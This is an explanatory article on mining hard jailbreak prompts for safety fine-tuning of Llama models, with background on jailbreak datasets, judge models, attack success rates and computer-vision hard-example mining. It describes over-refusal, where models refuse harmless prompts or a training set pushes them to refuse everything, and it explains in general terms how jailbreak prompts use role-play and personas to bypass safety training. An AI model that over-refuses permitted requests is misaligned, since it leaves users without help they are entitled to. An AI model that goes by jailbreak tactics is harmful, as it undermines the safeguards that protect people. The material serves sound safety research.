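# Hard-example mining for the safety fine-tuning of language models

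## What does it mean to fine-tune a model on its hardest safety prompts?

In hard-example mining, a developer picks the training examples on which the current model does worst from a large pool. The practice comes from computer vision. Safety fine-tuning of language models is further training that teaches a finished chat model to give fewer harmful answers. The examples in this case are prompts, and a prompt is hard for a model if the model often answers it harmfully.

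Suppose a developer puts three harmful prompts to a model 64 times each and gets 0, 6 and 50 harmful answers. The 0-of-64 prompt drops out, since the model shows no failure there to correct. The other two stay, with the 50-of-64 prompt ahead in the training order because it is harder. For each prompt that stays, the developer picks at random one of the model's own safe answers and trains the model to give that answer. (A 64-of-64 prompt would drop out too, because it leaves no safe answer to copy.)

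Direct evidence on this procedure comes from one workshop paper. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026), published at the *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (FAGEN) workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tested it on two small open models from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which have 8 and 3 billion parameters. The paper defines a prompt's harmful rate as the fraction of its answers that are harmful, and reports results after training on the half of the surviving prompts with the highest rates. For the larger model, the cutoff is a harmful rate of about 0.094, so the 6-of-64 prompt would sit right at it. The prompt would miss the smaller model's cutoff of about 0.125, or 8 in 64.

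Other studies are only indirectly relevant because they select prompts by a different rule or for a different kind of training. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers, and favours prompts of moderate difficulty. *SafeChain* (2025) samples five answers to each prompt from a large reasoning model and keeps the prompt only if all five are safe, which is nearly the opposite of hard-example mining. If the prompt that produced 50 harmful answers out of 64 had the same harmful rate on that model, it would pass this filter about once in 2,000 tries.

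### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, token $i$ has probability

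$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If a model has only two possible openings, one for a refusal and one for a compliant answer, and the refusal's score is higher by 2, it opens with the refusal 88% of the time at temperature 1. The rate is 98% at temperature 0.5 and 73% at temperature 2. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which always picks the top-scoring token. Each token depends on those before it, so one unlikely draw early on can turn a refusal into a full answer.

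*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this happens. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds at each temperature (each seed gives a new draw). A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. On Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the models in the workshop paper, the label changed between seeds for 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 23.6% at temperature 1. In theory, greedy decoding should give no changes. The changes seen at temperature 0 probably come from rounding differences in the graphics processors and some inconsistency in the judge.

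Some of these changes are only between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. Across all four models and all temperatures, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the answers became less coherent, so more randomness does not always lead to more harm.

The unstable prompts also clustered by topic. Of 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable by Larsen's measure (fewer than 16 of 20 answers got the same label), compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. So selecting prompts with mixed answers will pick up some for which it is unclear what counts as harmful.

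Larsen used plain requests. Mixed answers seem to be far more common on prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Gupta and colleagues found both harmful and safe answers among 64 draws for nearly half of their 5,000 prompts, though the comparison is loose because they drew more answers per prompt than Larsen did. They drew those answers at temperature 1 but tested the trained models with greedy decoding, and the two settings can give different results for the same prompt. The prompt with 6 harmful answers in 64 draws would most likely pass a greedy test, even though a user who tried it a few dozen times at temperature 1 should expect a harmful answer.

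### Safety training and jailbreaks

Before releasing a chat model, developers train it to follow instructions but refuse harmful requests, often using human or AI judgments of which answers are better. Both Llama models had already received this safety training. According to *DataShield* (2026), later fine-tuning, or inputs unlike those in the original training, may weaken a model's refusals. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly found that safeguards in general are improving but people can still get around them, according to heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026*.

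*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines a jailbreak prompt as an input crafted to bypass safety training. People write these prompts by hand or generate them automatically. The kind that matters for hard-example mining reads as ordinary prose. It puts a harmful request inside a role-play, a hypothetical scenario or a persona with looser rules, and the model then answers a request that it would have refused if asked directly.

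### Judges and the attack success rate

Gupta and colleagues had 64 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, or 320,000 answers per model, which is too many to label by hand. The usual solution is a judge, a classifier model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a label such as harmful or unharmful. They used three judges (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) and counted an answer as harmful when at least two labeled it harmful.

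Judges are also used to measure the attack success rate (ASR), the standard measure of how well a model resists attack. ASR is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful response, and it depends on how many tries each prompt gets. Gupta and colleagues generate one greedy answer per prompt, whereas *Mood Matters* (2026) counts a success if any of ten sampled answers is harmful. With ten tries, the 6-of-64 prompt would count as a success about 63% of the time.

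The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automatic evaluators on identical outputs. One set contained 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct under an attack that appends a computer-optimized string to each request. The ASR on this set ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator, while a human annotator's labels gave 5.0%. The evaluators define success differently. The simplest one searches for refusal phrases and counts any response without them as a success, while others check whether the response does what was requested, or whether the text itself is unsafe.

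Llama Guard 3 tended to over-count harmful responses in that comparison. Across 1,040 responses from two models, it missed only 3 of the 48 that the annotator labelled harmful, but it flagged 20 others. These figures rest on one annotator's judgment, and Wan and colleagues offer them as a reference point, not as the truth. Still, such errors are a reason to use a vote among three judges, which protects against one judge's quirks but can't correct errors that two or three of them share.

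Researchers disagree about how far to trust automatic judges in general. In *Mood Matters*, WildGuard agreed with human labels on 91.7% of 120 responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges against 6,642 human labels on the outputs of models under attack and found that accuracy often fell to near chance. That sample contained only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so it left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify.

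### Over-refusal and the WildJailbreak dataset

A model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the example "How to kill a python process", which contains a violent verb but asks how to stop a computer program. OR-Bench, an over-refusal test set that *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) builds on, has 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are benign.

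The prompts in the workshop paper's training pool come from WildJailbreak, a public safety-training dataset. To build it, Jiang, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, extracted about 105,000 uses of about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots. They then had language models rewrite plain prompts using two to seven of these tactics each, and discarded rewrites of harmful prompts if the rewrites had drifted off topic or no longer posed a risk. The dataset contains about 262,000 prompt-response pairs of four types.

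| Type of prompt | Pairs | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | A direct request for something harmful |
| Plain benign | 50,050 | A harmless request that shares keywords or sensitive topics with harmful ones |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | A harmful request rewritten as a jailbreak |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | A harmless request rewritten to look like a jailbreak |

Hard-example mining draws on adversarial harmful prompts. Adversarial benign prompts exist because a model can learn from jailbreaks to refuse any prompt with role-play or an elaborate set-up, even when the request is harmless.

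Jiang and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. With adversarial harmful prompts as the only safety data, the ASR on held-out jailbreaks was 1.0%, but the model refused 54.8% of held-out adversarial benign prompts. When the safety data also included adversarial benign prompts, the refusal rate fell to 2.8%, while the ASR rose to 2.5%.

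The loss in that trade was unusually small, possibly because of the set-up. Jiang and colleagues trained a base model with no safety training on hundreds of thousands of examples, most of them ordinary instructions, whereas Gupta and colleagues used a few thousand examples at most to train chat models that already refused some harmless prompts.

### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Once the prompts are chosen, the training itself is conventional. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a target response $y$, and training adjusts the model to make the target more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss,

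$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the target's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the model already gives every token of the target a probability near 1, the loss is close to zero and training has little to change. The harmful answers never enter this formula. They lose probability only because the target gains it.

WildJailbreak supplies a target for every prompt. For adversarial harmful prompts, the target is a refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for the plain version of the same request. Gupta and colleagues instead take the target from the 64 answers that the model itself produced. Any answer that the judges vote unharmful can be the target, including one that plays along with the scenario but leaves out the dangerous part rather than refusing.

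Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen, Wallis and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which most small fine-tuning experiments now use. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable correction,

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, together called an adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 (the shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$) has about 131,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. The loss stays the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) describes. Since the original weights don't change, an experimenter can also keep one copy of the model and swap adapters in and out, which is how Gupta and colleagues compared their training variants.

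How well LoRA performs compared with full fine-tuning depends on where the adapters go. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but did clearly worse when the adapters covered only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. Gupta and colleagues put adapters on only two of the attention matrices. However, Thinking Machines measured loss on instruction and reasoning data, and nobody has checked whether adapters covering more of the network would change the refusal rates in the workshop paper.

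## Where does hard-example mining come from?

Hard-example mining began in object detection, the branch of computer vision that locates things such as faces or cars in a photograph. A detector usually treats this as many separate classification problems, deciding which object, if any, each rectangular region of the image contains. Nearly all regions contain only background, such as sky or grass.

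When a detector slides a window across the whole image, background regions can outnumber objects by as much as 100,000 to 1, according to *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016). Later detectors first propose a couple of thousand promising regions, which reduces the imbalance, but the ratio may still be 70 to 1.

With 100,000 background regions for every object, a detector that labeled every region "background" would be right 99.999% of the time. Random sampling doesn't help much, because if each training step used 128 regions drawn at random, only about one step in 800 would include an object. The background regions would mostly be patches of sky that the detector already classifies correctly, so it would learn almost nothing from them. Developers want the small fraction of background regions that the detector mistakes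 for objects.

### Bootstrapping and hard negative mining

Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, faced this problem when they trained a small neural network to tell faces from non-faces in windows of 19 by 19 pixels. Faces were easy to collect. They started with about 1,000 mugshots and added mirrored and slightly rotated copies, which gave them 4,150 examples. Non-faces were the difficulty, because almost every window in every photograph is one. They collected these with a loop that they called a "boot-strap" strategy:

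1. Start with a small set of non-faces.
2. Train the classifier on the faces and the current non-faces.
3. Run the detector on random images, and add every non-face that it mistakes for a face to the training set.
4. Return to step 2.

The final training set had 43,166 non-faces, about ten for every face. The finished system found 96.3% of the faces in 301 laboratory mugshots with 3 false alarms, and 79.9% of the 149 faces in a harder set of 23 images with 5 false alarms. These figures don't show how much the loop contributed. Sung and Poggio varied the classifier, the distance measure and the face model, but did not compare their non-faces with a random set of the same size. They justified the loop by arguing that examples the classifier gets wrong should steer it away from its current mistakes.

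The practice later became known as hard negative mining, a negative being an example with no object in it. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, proved that one form of it loses nothing compared with training on all the data. Their proof concerns support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that give each example $x$ a score $f_\beta(x)$ and aim for at least 1 on objects and at most −1 on background. With labels $y = 1$ for objects and $y = -1$ for background, training minimizes

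$$L(\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i f_\beta(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ holds the model's weights and $C$ sets how much errors count. A background window with a score of −1.7 adds nothing to the sum. One with a score of −0.4 adds 0.6, although the classifier has put it on the correct side of zero, and one with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5. Felzenszwalb and colleagues call an example hard if $y f_\beta(x) < 1$, so the definition covers narrow successes as well as outright errors.

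Their algorithm keeps a small working set of examples, the cache. It trains the SVM fully on the cache, throws out easy examples, searches the whole dataset for hard ones that the cache lacks, adds some, and trains again. It stops when the cache already contains every hard example in the dataset. At that point, the model is exactly the one that training on the whole dataset would have produced. Every example outside the cache has a loss of zero, so including it would not change the total, and since extra examples can only add loss, no other setting of the weights could do better. The loop must also end at some point, because the lowest achievable loss on the cache rises with each change that matters and there are only finitely many possible caches. (In practice, Felzenszwalb and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds under a memory limit, since one image alone can yield 100,000 negatives.)

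The proof holds only if easy examples have a loss of exactly zero. The cross-entropy loss, which is used to train most neural networks and all the language models discussed here, is always above zero, so leaving out the easy examples changes what the model learns. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that researchers who used bootstrapping with small neural networks or boosted decision trees usually ran a single round and had no proof that it converged. There is no such proof for mining hard prompts either, so only experiments can show whether the discarded examples mattered.

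### Online hard example mining

Bootstrapping and the SVM method both alternate between running a frozen model to find examples it gets wrong and using those examples in training. Deep networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which makes hundreds of thousands of small updates, each based on a small batch of examples. Freezing the network every so often to search tens or hundreds of images would have made training too slow.

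Fast R-CNN, a leading detector of the time, therefore used fixed rules instead of hard negative mining. Each training step sampled 128 regions from two images. A quarter of the regions contained objects, and the rest were background regions that slightly overlapped an object, chosen on the assumption that near misses would be the most confusing. Removing or raising the one-quarter share lowered accuracy by about 3 points. The overlap rule also left out difficult background far from any object.

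Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that two images already contain about 4,000 candidate regions, which is enough to search within a single training step. The model then has to stay frozen for only that one step. Their algorithm, online hard example mining (OHEM), works as follows:

1. The main part of the network processes each of the two images once and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that all regions of that image share.
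2. A smaller network reads each region's part of the map and computes a loss for all 4,000 or so regions. The loss combines the error in naming the object with the error in placing its box.
3. The algorithm sorts the regions by loss.
4. It removes near-duplicates. Starting with the highest-loss region, it deletes every lower-loss region that overlaps it heavily, then moves on to the next region still on the list. "Heavily" means that the area the two regions share is more than 0.7 of the area they cover together.
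5. It keeps the worst 128 regions, or 64 per image.
6. The network runs a backward pass, the computation that works out how to change the weights, on these 128 regions only. After the update, the next step begins with two new images.

Without step 4, copies of a few errors could fill the 128 places. If the network fails to recognize a chair, for example, every box drawn around that chair has a high loss.

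Searching all the regions adds little computation because most of the work goes into the feature map, which the regions share. The backward pass does not need to be larger than before, but the simplest implementation still ran it on every region and multiplied most of the results by zero. Using a second, read-only copy of the small network for the search made training more than twice as fast as in that implementation.

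OHEM does not fix how many of the 128 regions contain objects. If the network gets worse at some class, its loss on that class rises until those regions are among the worst 128 and the network trains on them again. An image with a clearly visible car may supply only background regions, and one with a plain sky behind an odd-looking bird may supply only regions that show the bird. Shrivastava and colleagues dropped the requirement that a quarter of the regions contain objects, with no ill effect. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), which Girshick also co-authored, tested OHEM on a different type of detector. In three matched comparisons, requiring one object region for every three background regions lowered OHEM's accuracy by 1.7 to 3.6 points.

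This self-correction works only if the algorithm keeps measuring the losses as the model changes and the neglected class is among the candidates. OHEM meets both conditions because it ranks every region of the two images by loss at every step.

### What OHEM gained and what it cost

The standard measure of a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms, averaged over object classes. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 classes, OHEM raised Fast R-CNN's mAP from 67.2 to 69.9, and on the 2012 edition from 65.7 to 69.8. On COCO, a larger and harder benchmark that also requires tighter boxes, the score (called AP there) rose from 19.7 to 22.6. The COCO comparison is a little less controlled because its baseline came from the public leaderboard, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues retrained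 the 67.2 baseline themselves on the same schedule.

They also say that OHEM helps more as the training data grows, but the VOC results are mixed. With extra training images, the gain grew from 2.7 to 4.6 points on the 2007 test but shrank from 4.1 to 3.5 on the 2012 test.

Some classes got worse even though the averages improved. On VOC 2007, scores rose from 37.8 to 46.5 for bottles and from 68.1 to 75.9 for television screens, while they fell from 74.6 to 71.2 for aeroplanes and from 68.7 to 66.2 for sofas. Shrivastava and colleagues call it an open question why some classes benefit so much more than others.

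Selecting hard regions with OHEM gave higher accuracy than training on nearly all regions. Shrivastava and colleagues made this comparison because easy regions have a low loss and so change the weights little, which means that training on every region should concentrate on the hard ones anyway. They raised the number of regions per step from 128 to 2,048 and retuned the learning rate. With two images per step, where 2,048 is about half of the candidates, the larger network reached 68.7 mAP, against 69.9 for OHEM. About half of OHEM's advantage over the standard recipe therefore came from processing more regions. With one image per step, where 2,048 covers nearly all the candidates, the gap was wider, at 67.5 against 69.7.

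Selecting hard regions with online hard example mining (OHEM) did not make the network worse on the rest. The average loss over all regions in the training images, including easy ones, was measured every 20,000 steps, and OHEM had the lowest loss of all the methods compared.

With mining, a training step on the larger network took 1.00 seconds instead of 0.57 and needed 2.3 gigabytes more memory. Over the 80,000 steps of the VOC 2007 runs, that comes to about 22 hours instead of 13. Finding hard prompts takes far more computation per candidate, because a language model has to write many full answers to each prompt before anyone can tell how often it fails, whereas computing a region's loss takes one forward pass.

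### When the hardest examples are the wrong ones

OHEM makes an all-or-nothing choice. The worst 128 regions count fully and the others not at all. Lin and colleagues proposed keeping every region and reducing the weight of the easy ones. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the ordinary cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_t$, and the focal loss is

$$\mathrm{FL}(p_t) = -(1 - p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t.$$

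With $\gamma = 2$, the value that worked best, a region with $p_t = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its loss, while one with $p_t = 0.1$ keeps 81%.

Suppose an image has 1,000 easy regions with $p_t = 0.9$ and one hard region with $p_t = 0.1$. Under cross-entropy, the easy regions have a total loss of about 105 and the hard one has a loss of 2.3, so the easy ones dominate the update. Under the focal loss, the totals are about 1.05 and 1.87, so the hard region outweighs all the easy ones combined without discarding any of them.

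Lin and colleagues compared the two methods on a one-stage detector, which skips the proposal step and classifies about 100,000 locations per image directly. On COCO, the focal loss reached 36.0 AP. The best of nine OHEM settings reached 32.8 and the worst 24.0, so OHEM also needed careful tuning. However, OHEM was designed for a different kind of detector. Picking 128 locations out of 100,000 discards 99.9% of them, compared with about 97% of the regions in Fast R-CNN. Training on the hardest half of a set of prompts discards only half of them, so this result is weak evidence against doing that. It does show that training can concentrate on difficult examples without a hard cutoff, and that in at least one setting this clearly worked better.

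Face recognition ran into a different problem. The system described by Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, turns each photograph of a face into a point in space, with the aim that photographs of the same person lie close together. It trains on triplets: an anchor photograph, a second photograph of the same person (the positive) and one of somebody else (the negative). If $d_p$ and $d_n$ are the squared distances from the anchor to the positive and to the negative, the loss is

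$$\max(0,\; d_p - d_n + 0.2),$$

which is zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by a margin of 0.2.

Most triplets meet this condition early on and then contribute nothing to training, so Schroff and colleagues had to look for hard ones. But they found that choosing the hardest negatives, the faces of other people closest to the anchor, could make the network collapse and map every face to the same point. This may be because collapse can lower the loss on such triplets. If the positive is at a distance of 0.5 from the anchor and the negative is at 0.3, the formula gives a loss of 0.4. If all faces move to one point, both distances become zero and the loss falls to 0.2.

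To prevent this collapse, Schroff and colleagues chose "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin. A stranger at 0.6 has a loss of 0.1, which a collapse would raise to 0.2. Semi-hard triplets therefore discourage the collapse that the hardest triplets encourage. Schroff and colleagues report that they encountered the collapse in practice, but they give no figures comparing the two ways of choosing negatives.

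Safety training also has a useless solution, a model that refuses every request, and training only on harmful prompts does not penalize it. The parallel is loose, since fine-tuning a finished chat model is much gentler than training a network from scratch, but in both cases a degenerate model can score as well as a good one on the hard examples alone.

A more general weakness is that hard examples are often mislabelled. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", a good classifier's correct answer will keep counting as an error, and the photograph will stay at the top of the ranking. Schroff and colleagues expected mislabelled and poorly imaged faces to dominate the hardest examples in their full dataset, which was one reason they searched only within batches of about 1,800 faces. Lin and colleagues observe that robust losses, the standard tool against outliers, give less weight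 to examples with large errors, whereas the focal loss does the opposite.

In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) object to selecting high-loss points mainly because these are often mislabelled. A 2021 version of the paper, under the same title, tested this on three image datasets in which 10% of the labels were random. The points with the highest loss were overwhelmingly mislabelled, and training on them did far worse than training on a random selection. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (2021) reports that two methods for speeding up training failed in the same way because they kept selecting corrupted examples.

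The problem also occurs with text. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) tracked a language model's confidence in each example's assigned label during training. Examples where confidence stayed low were frequently labelling errors. Those where it went up and down formed a separate group, which the paper calls ambiguous.

Mindermann and colleagues propose choosing training points by how much they would reduce the model's loss on new data. This excludes points the model has already learned and points that can't be learned. On Clothing-1M, a large set of web images, their method needed 18 times fewer steps than random order and ended with 2% higher accuracy. High-loss selection can work well on curated data but can fail when the labels are noisy. OHEM probably avoided the worst of this problem because people had drawn and named the boxes in VOC and COCO by hand.

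For prompts, judge models supply the labels, and a judge's error can waste a training example or teach the model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose a jailbreak-style prompt asks for something harmless, but the judges keep marking the model's helpful answers as harmful. The prompt gets a high harmful rate and moves to the top of the ranking. The answers that the judges accept as safe will then mostly be refusals, so the model learns to refuse the request. Gupta and colleagues use a three-judge vote, which makes this less likely, but they don't describe checking the top-ranked prompts by hand.

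### From regions to prompts

Hard-example mining had spread well beyond detection before anyone applied it to chat models. For example, Lin, Ji and colleagues use it in *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* for adversarial training, which makes a network more robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. Gupta and colleagues name OHEM as the idea they adapt to safety fine-tuning, but the order of steps in their method is closer to the older bootstrapping loop. A frozen model first searches a large pool for its own failures, and training follows in a single round.

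The table sets OHEM beside their procedure. The eligible pool is the set of prompts with a harmful rate above 0 and below 1.

| Part of the method | OHEM | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Image region, about 4,000 per step | Adversarial harmful prompt, 5,000 in all |
| Difficulty score | Loss on the region | Harmful rate over 64 sampled responses |
| Selection | Worst 128 | Hardest half of the eligible pool |
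| Correct answer | Human annotation | One of the model's own safe responses |
| Time of scoring | At every training step | Once, before training |
| Removal of near-duplicates | Yes, for overlaps above 0.7 | No counterpart |
| Self-correcting balance | Yes, through the losses | No counterpart |

Harmful rate matches loss only approximately. OHEM scores examples by the same loss that training then reduces. The harmful rate counts bad answers, while training reduces the loss on one particular good answer. For example, a long, unusual safe answer to an easy prompt can have a higher loss than a stock refusal to a hard one.

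Selection doesn't balance harmful and harmless prompts because it draws only from the harmful ones. If training makes the model worse on harmless prompts, the ones it gets wrong still can't be selected for training. In one version of their training, Gupta and colleagues address this by alternating harmful and adversarial benign prompts 1:1, a fixed ratio set by hand, much like the one that OHEM made unnecessary.

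The lack of duplicate removal matters more when the prompts are similar. WildJailbreak contains more adversarial harmful prompts than plain ones, so some plain requests must have several rewrites. The 5,000 sampled prompts are about 6% of the 82,728 in the dataset, so two rewrites of the same request should rarely both be in the sample. Similar topics and jailbreak tactics are more likely to cause problems. If the hardest half has a cluster like the copyright requests among Larsen's unstable prompts, training will count nearly the same failure many times, as OHEM would if it didn't remove duplicates and counted forty boxes around one chair.

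## How is a prompt's difficulty estimated from the model's own responses?

Gupta and colleagues score a prompt's difficulty by its harmful rate, which they measured separately for each of their two Llama models. Each model wrote 64 responses at temperature 1 to every one of 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts, and a majority vote of WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3 labeled the responses. As a formula, a prompt $p$ with responses $r_1, \dots, r_K$ has the harmful rate

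$$\mathrm{hr}(p) = \frac{1}{K}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \text{at least two judges label } r_i \text{ harmful} \,\}\bigr|,$$

with $K = 64$. The prompt enters the eligible pool if $0 < \mathrm{hr}(p) < 1$.

Scoring takes a lot of computation. The judges have to give 960,000 verdicts on each model's 320,000 responses. The hardest half of the larger model's pool contains only 1,194 prompts, so the model writes about 270 responses for every prompt in it. (Some other studies score difficulty from embeddings or rewards instead.)

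### How harmful rates are distributed

On the 8B model, 2,607 of the 5,000 prompts never got a harmful response, 5 always did, and the other 2,388 were eligible. On the 3B model, 2,504 never did, 8 always did, and 2,488 were eligible. Most eligible prompts have low rates of harmful responses. The last column below estimates how the 8B model's harmful responses divide among the eligible prompts.

| Harmful rate | Prompts, 8B | Prompts, 3B | Share of harmful responses, 8B |
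|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not eligible) | 2,607 | 2,504 | – |
| Under 5% | 741 | 700 | 4% |
| 5–10% | 502 | 465 | 7% |
| 10–20% | 339 | 360 | 10% |
| 20–40% | 370 | 406 | 22% |
| 40–60% | 197 | 267 | 19% |
| 60–80% | 124 | 174 | 17% |
| 80% or more | 115 | 116 | 20% |
| 100% (not eligible) | 5 | 8 | – |

The estimate assumes that each group's average rate is the midpoint of its range. For example, the 370 prompts with harmful-response rates between 20% and 40% received 23,680 responses, and at a rate of 30% about 7,100 of those were harmful. The total across all groups is about 32,400 harmful responses. The hardest half of the pool, made up of the 1,145 prompts at 10% or above and 49 from the group just below, accounts for about 29,100 of them, or 90%. The same calculation for the 3B model gives 89%. Leaving out the easier half therefore removes only about a tenth of the sampled harmful responses.

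About 470 of the 8B model's eligible prompts failed exactly once in 64 responses. (The paper's text and its table disagree slightly about these easy prompts. The text says that 76% of the easier half failed at most 3 times, whereas the table puts only 62% below 5%. Rounding 3 in 64, which is 4.7%, up to 5% would explain the difference.)

### Sampling error

The rate measured from 64 responses estimates the model's true rate, the rate that an unlimited number of responses would show. If 6 of 64 responses are harmful, the measured rate is 9.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 19%. For 50 of 64, it runs from about 67% to 86%. Halving the width of these intervals takes four times as many responses, and with 24 harmful responses in 256, the interval would still be about 6% to 14%.

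The cutoff for the hardest half of the 8B pool is 6 harmful responses in 64, so chance decides which side of it many prompts fall on. If two prompts have true rates of 8% and 12%, the 8% prompt gets more harmful responses than the 12% prompt about 18% of the time, and they tie another 9% of the time. Such errors hardly matter for prompts far from the cutoff, since a prompt with a true rate of 50% will almost never score below 6 in 64.

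Sampling error has a larger effect on which prompts seem never to fail. A prompt with a true failure rate of 1% has a 53% chance of showing no failures in 64 responses, and one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 94% chance. A result of 0 in 64 is compatible with any true rate up to about 4.6%. So the 2,607 prompts that "never failed" include both nearly perfectly safe prompts and ones that fail about once in a few hundred tries.

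Many requests that get a harmless output under greedy decoding can get a harmful one when the model is sampled enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) define a query's risk as the probability that the model's output is harmful, which the harmful rate estimates. They put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models and sampled 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful output to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

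The number of samples affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful outputs to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

These figures depend on a single automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000, then with 10,000 outputs per request, 63% of requests with only safe outputs would appear to have failed at least once. Such a high error rate is unlikely, because it would have pushed Olmo's figure far above 17.9%. If the judge errs equally often on both models' outputs, at least 68% of the requests really got a harmful output from Llama.

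If Gupta and colleagues had drawn more than 64 responses per prompt, many of the 2,607 prompts would have moved into the pool, nearly all of them at the bottom, with very low rates. Because the hardest half is defined as a share of the pool, a larger pool would also have lowered the cutoff and brought easier prompts into training. Which prompts count as the hardest half therefore depends on how many responses are drawn per prompt.

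### Estimating all the rates together

Harmful rates differ from prompt to prompt, and a statistical model of how they differ can improve the estimate for each prompt. Refusal rates vary too, as the benign prompts in the workshop paper illustrate. Gupta and colleagues sampled only four responses to each of these prompts, because they needed just one that was not a refusal. On average, the 8B model refused 17.5% of the time. If every prompt had that refusal rate, all four responses would be refusals for about 1 prompt in 1,000. The actual figure was about 90 in 1,000, so the refusals must be concentrated on particular prompts.

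Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe such differences with a Beta-binomial model. It assumes that each prompt's true rate $\theta$ comes from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and when $\alpha$ is well below 1, many prompts have rates close to zero. Given $\theta$, each of a prompt's $n$ responses is harmful with probability $\theta$, independently of the others. The probability of seeing $k$ harmful responses is then

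$$\Pr(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\; n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To fit the model, Feng and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts for all prompts most probable. They advise against the simpler method of computing $k/n$ for each prompt and fitting a curve to the results, because it treats noisy rates as exact. In a simulation with 159 prompts, 10 responses per prompt gave much better estimates than 5, and 50 were nearly as good as 1,000. The fitted values hold only for one set of prompts, one model and one judge, so they don't carry over to other experiments.

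Gupta and colleagues did not fit this model, but their counts are enough to fit it roughly. Values of about $\alpha = 0.16$ and $\beta = 1.4$ approximately reproduce the 8B model's average failure rate of 10% over all 5,000 prompts and its 2,607 prompts without a failure. The fitted curve then predicts about 220 prompts with a failure rate of 60% or more, and the experiment found 244. It is less accurate for rates of 80% or more, predicting about 75 prompts when there were 120. It also predicts that about 1,800 prompts would be eligible for the pool with 16 responses per prompt, and about 3,200 with 640.

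Once the curve is known, it can correct each prompt's own estimate. After $k$ harmful responses in $n$, the prompt's rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha + k$ and $\beta + n - k$, and its average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}.$$

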